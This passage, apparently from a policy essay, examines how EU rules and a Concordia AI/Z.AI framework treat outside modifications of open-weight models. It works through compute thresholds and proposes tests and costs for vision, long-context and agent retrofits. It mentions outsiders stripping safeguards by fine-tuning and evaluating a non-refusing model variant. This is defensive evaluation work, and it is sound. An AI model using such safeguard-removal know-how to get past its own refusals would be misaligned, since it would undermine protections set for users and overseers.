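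A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission has accepted as adequate. Its chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, bears on retrofits in several places:

- Signatories recognise that an assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that people may combine with the model, and the computing power available when it runs.
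- They agree to test the model in the types of input and output relevant to each risk.
- They have to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability.
- They have to update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example through further training or new tools, or if people begin to integrate it into other systems in a materially different way.

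The chapter's list of possible sources of risk also includes the ability to process several types of data, use tools, operate computers and control physical systems. A developer following this text could hardly ignore an obvious retrofit. But the passage about foreseeable architecture is in the introductory principles, not the specific measures, and it does not mention image input added by an outsider. A signatory that judged image input irrelevant to a particular risk could argue that a text-only test was enough.

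The duty to update a report is of limited use for open weights. The chapter counts other people's use of a model as use, so a capability added by an outsider could plausibly be a reason for an update. But withdrawing the model, one of the responses the chapter lists for an unacceptable risk, does not remove copies that others have downloaded.

Many open-weight developers have not signed the code. In September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, but they can show that they do in another way.

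Some important open models may fall outside the systemic-risk rules altogether. The Commission's method for estimating training operations multiplies the number of processors, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each processor and the fraction of that speed actually used. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million H100-hours. The Commission puts an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second, so even at full speed the total would be

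2.1 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^24

Based on its published training time alone, gpt-oss-120b used fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations, so the EU AI Act would not presume that it poses a systemic risk. The Commission can also count work such as generating private training data, which might raise the total, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

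### What the EU asks of people who modify models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a person who modifies a model can become its legal provider, with duties of their own, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a practical sign of such a change.

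If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10^23 operations (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

Take the hobbyist who added vision to gpt-oss-20b with seven hours of training on one A100. The Commission's own example puts the peak speed of an A100 at 300 trillion operations per second. At full speed throughout, the training would have used

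7 × 3,600 × 300 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^18 operations

This is about 1/4,400 of the fixed threshold. A hobbyist who could estimate the amount of original training would use a third of that estimate as the threshold instead, but the answer would almost certainly be the same.

Much larger retrofits also fall below the threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its version of gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, on about 380 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 8.2 × 10^21 operations, a quarter of the fixed threshold, excluding the vision encoder and the reinforcement learning. For gpt-oss-120b, whose training time is public, a modifier would need about 700,000 H100-hours to reach a third of the original training time.

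Someone whose modification passes the threshold has to assess and reduce severe risks only if the original model was already classed as a systemic risk. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, they have to document the change, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. Open-source releases can be exempt from some of this paperwork.

The Commission defends the threshold by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. It expects few people to reach the threshold at present and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. The FAQ presents the high threshold as a way to protect ordinary developers from unnecessary work.

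But training compute is a poor measure of what a retrofit adds. Replacing a harness or raising a YaRN factor requires no training. OpenCUA raised a model's score on computer tasks from 5% to 45% with about 266 billion tokens, while a modern language model usually trains on many trillions. The guidelines are not binding and call for judgement in each case, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly. But a builder who relies on the one-third rule will almost never have to reassess anything, so any testing of common retrofits under these rules will have to be done by the original developer.

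### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues come closer to recommending that developers test retrofits. In their framework, they ask developers to consider a range of possible later versions of a model instead of a single system, and to judge capability by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get from the weights.

The changes they list include fine-tuning, compression, merging two models, removing some of the weights and editing particular behaviours. Most of their examples concern attackers who remove safeguards, and the list doesn't include added image input or a longer context window, so a developer could follow it closely and still test only text.

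The framework also tells developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change in training data, later training, architecture, tool use, agent abilities or release method. Adding a vision encoder arguably changes the architecture, but the passage seems to concern changes the developer makes, since an outsider has no duty to report a retrofit to the developer. The simplest improvement would be to add new input types, longer context and stronger harnesses to the list of later versions that developers should consider before release.

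The framework is voluntary and has no penalties. Its main influence may come from Z.AI, which publishes text-only models that outsiders have already given vision.

### A practicable set of tests

A developer could cover the most likely additions to a text model by building one strong version of each:

1. Connect an existing vision encoder through a trained projector. Keep all the image tokens, which helps with reading text.
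2. Double the context window with a larger scaling factor, followed by a short period of training on long documents.
3. Run the model in a strong public harness that combines screen control with program code and checks whether the task is finished.
4. Fine-tune the model once on successful agent runs.

The developer should first check that each addition works. If the vision version answers questions equally well with and without the pictures, a low score on a dangerous-capability test does not measure the effect of vision. The developer also needs a version of the model that does not refuse requests, because otherwise a low score may mean only that the model declined to answer.

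The developer would then run its usual tests of dangerous capabilities on the six configurations described above, restoring any omitted image questions. It should also test refusals with images and tools, since refusals in text are a poor guide to refusals with either. To measure the effect of long context, the developer could supply technical documents to a model with little knowledge of the subject and see how much they help.

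#### The cost

Published projects give a rough idea of what such additions would cost for a model like gpt-oss-120b. The table uses a price of $3 per hour for an A100, which is about what the hobbyist paid.

| Part | Project used for the estimate | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | The first LLaVA, with 7 billion parameters | 112 | $340 |
| Longer context | YaRN extension of Llama 2 7B to 65,536 tokens | 256 | $770 |
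| Agent fine-tune | OpenCUA-7B | 24,600 | $73,800 |
| General agent tests | OSWorld 2.0 at Kimi K2.6's cost per task, with six configurations run three times each | Not applicable | $12,800 |
| Total | | About 25,000 | About $88,000 |

Most of the cost is the agent fine-tune, and without it the training would cost little more than $1,000. gpt-oss-120b uses fewer parameters per token than OpenCUA-7B, but it needs far more memory, so the real cost could be several times higher. If the cost rose in proportion to the parameters used per token, the same fine-tune would cost about $420,000 for a model the size of GLM 5.2, which uses 40 billion.

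Even so, 25,000 A100-hours is about 0.4% of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b originally, based on the Commission's speed figures for the two processors. A company that can afford to train such a model can afford these additions. Staff and specialised tests would probably cost more than the computing, although a developer that already has such tests could reuse them.

#### A margin for what is untested

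The developer should also state how much better an outsider's version might be. Suppose a developer will withhold any model that scores 50% or more on a test with images, and its best configuration scores 35%. Light vision retrofits have trailed official models by about 20 points at reading text in images. Adding that margin gives 55%, which is over the limit, so the developer should build a better vision version or add safeguards before release. A margin taken from one benchmark may be wrong for another, but publishing it lets others challenge it.

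The tests would still not cover some additions, such as robot control, sound input and encoders that nobody has published yet. The EU's safety chapter already asks signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, and a developer could list these additions there. The chapter also suggests watching software repositories and public forums after release. If an outside version clearly outperformed the developer's own, the developer could repeat the most important tests on it, warn people who defend against misuse, and use a larger margin for the next model.
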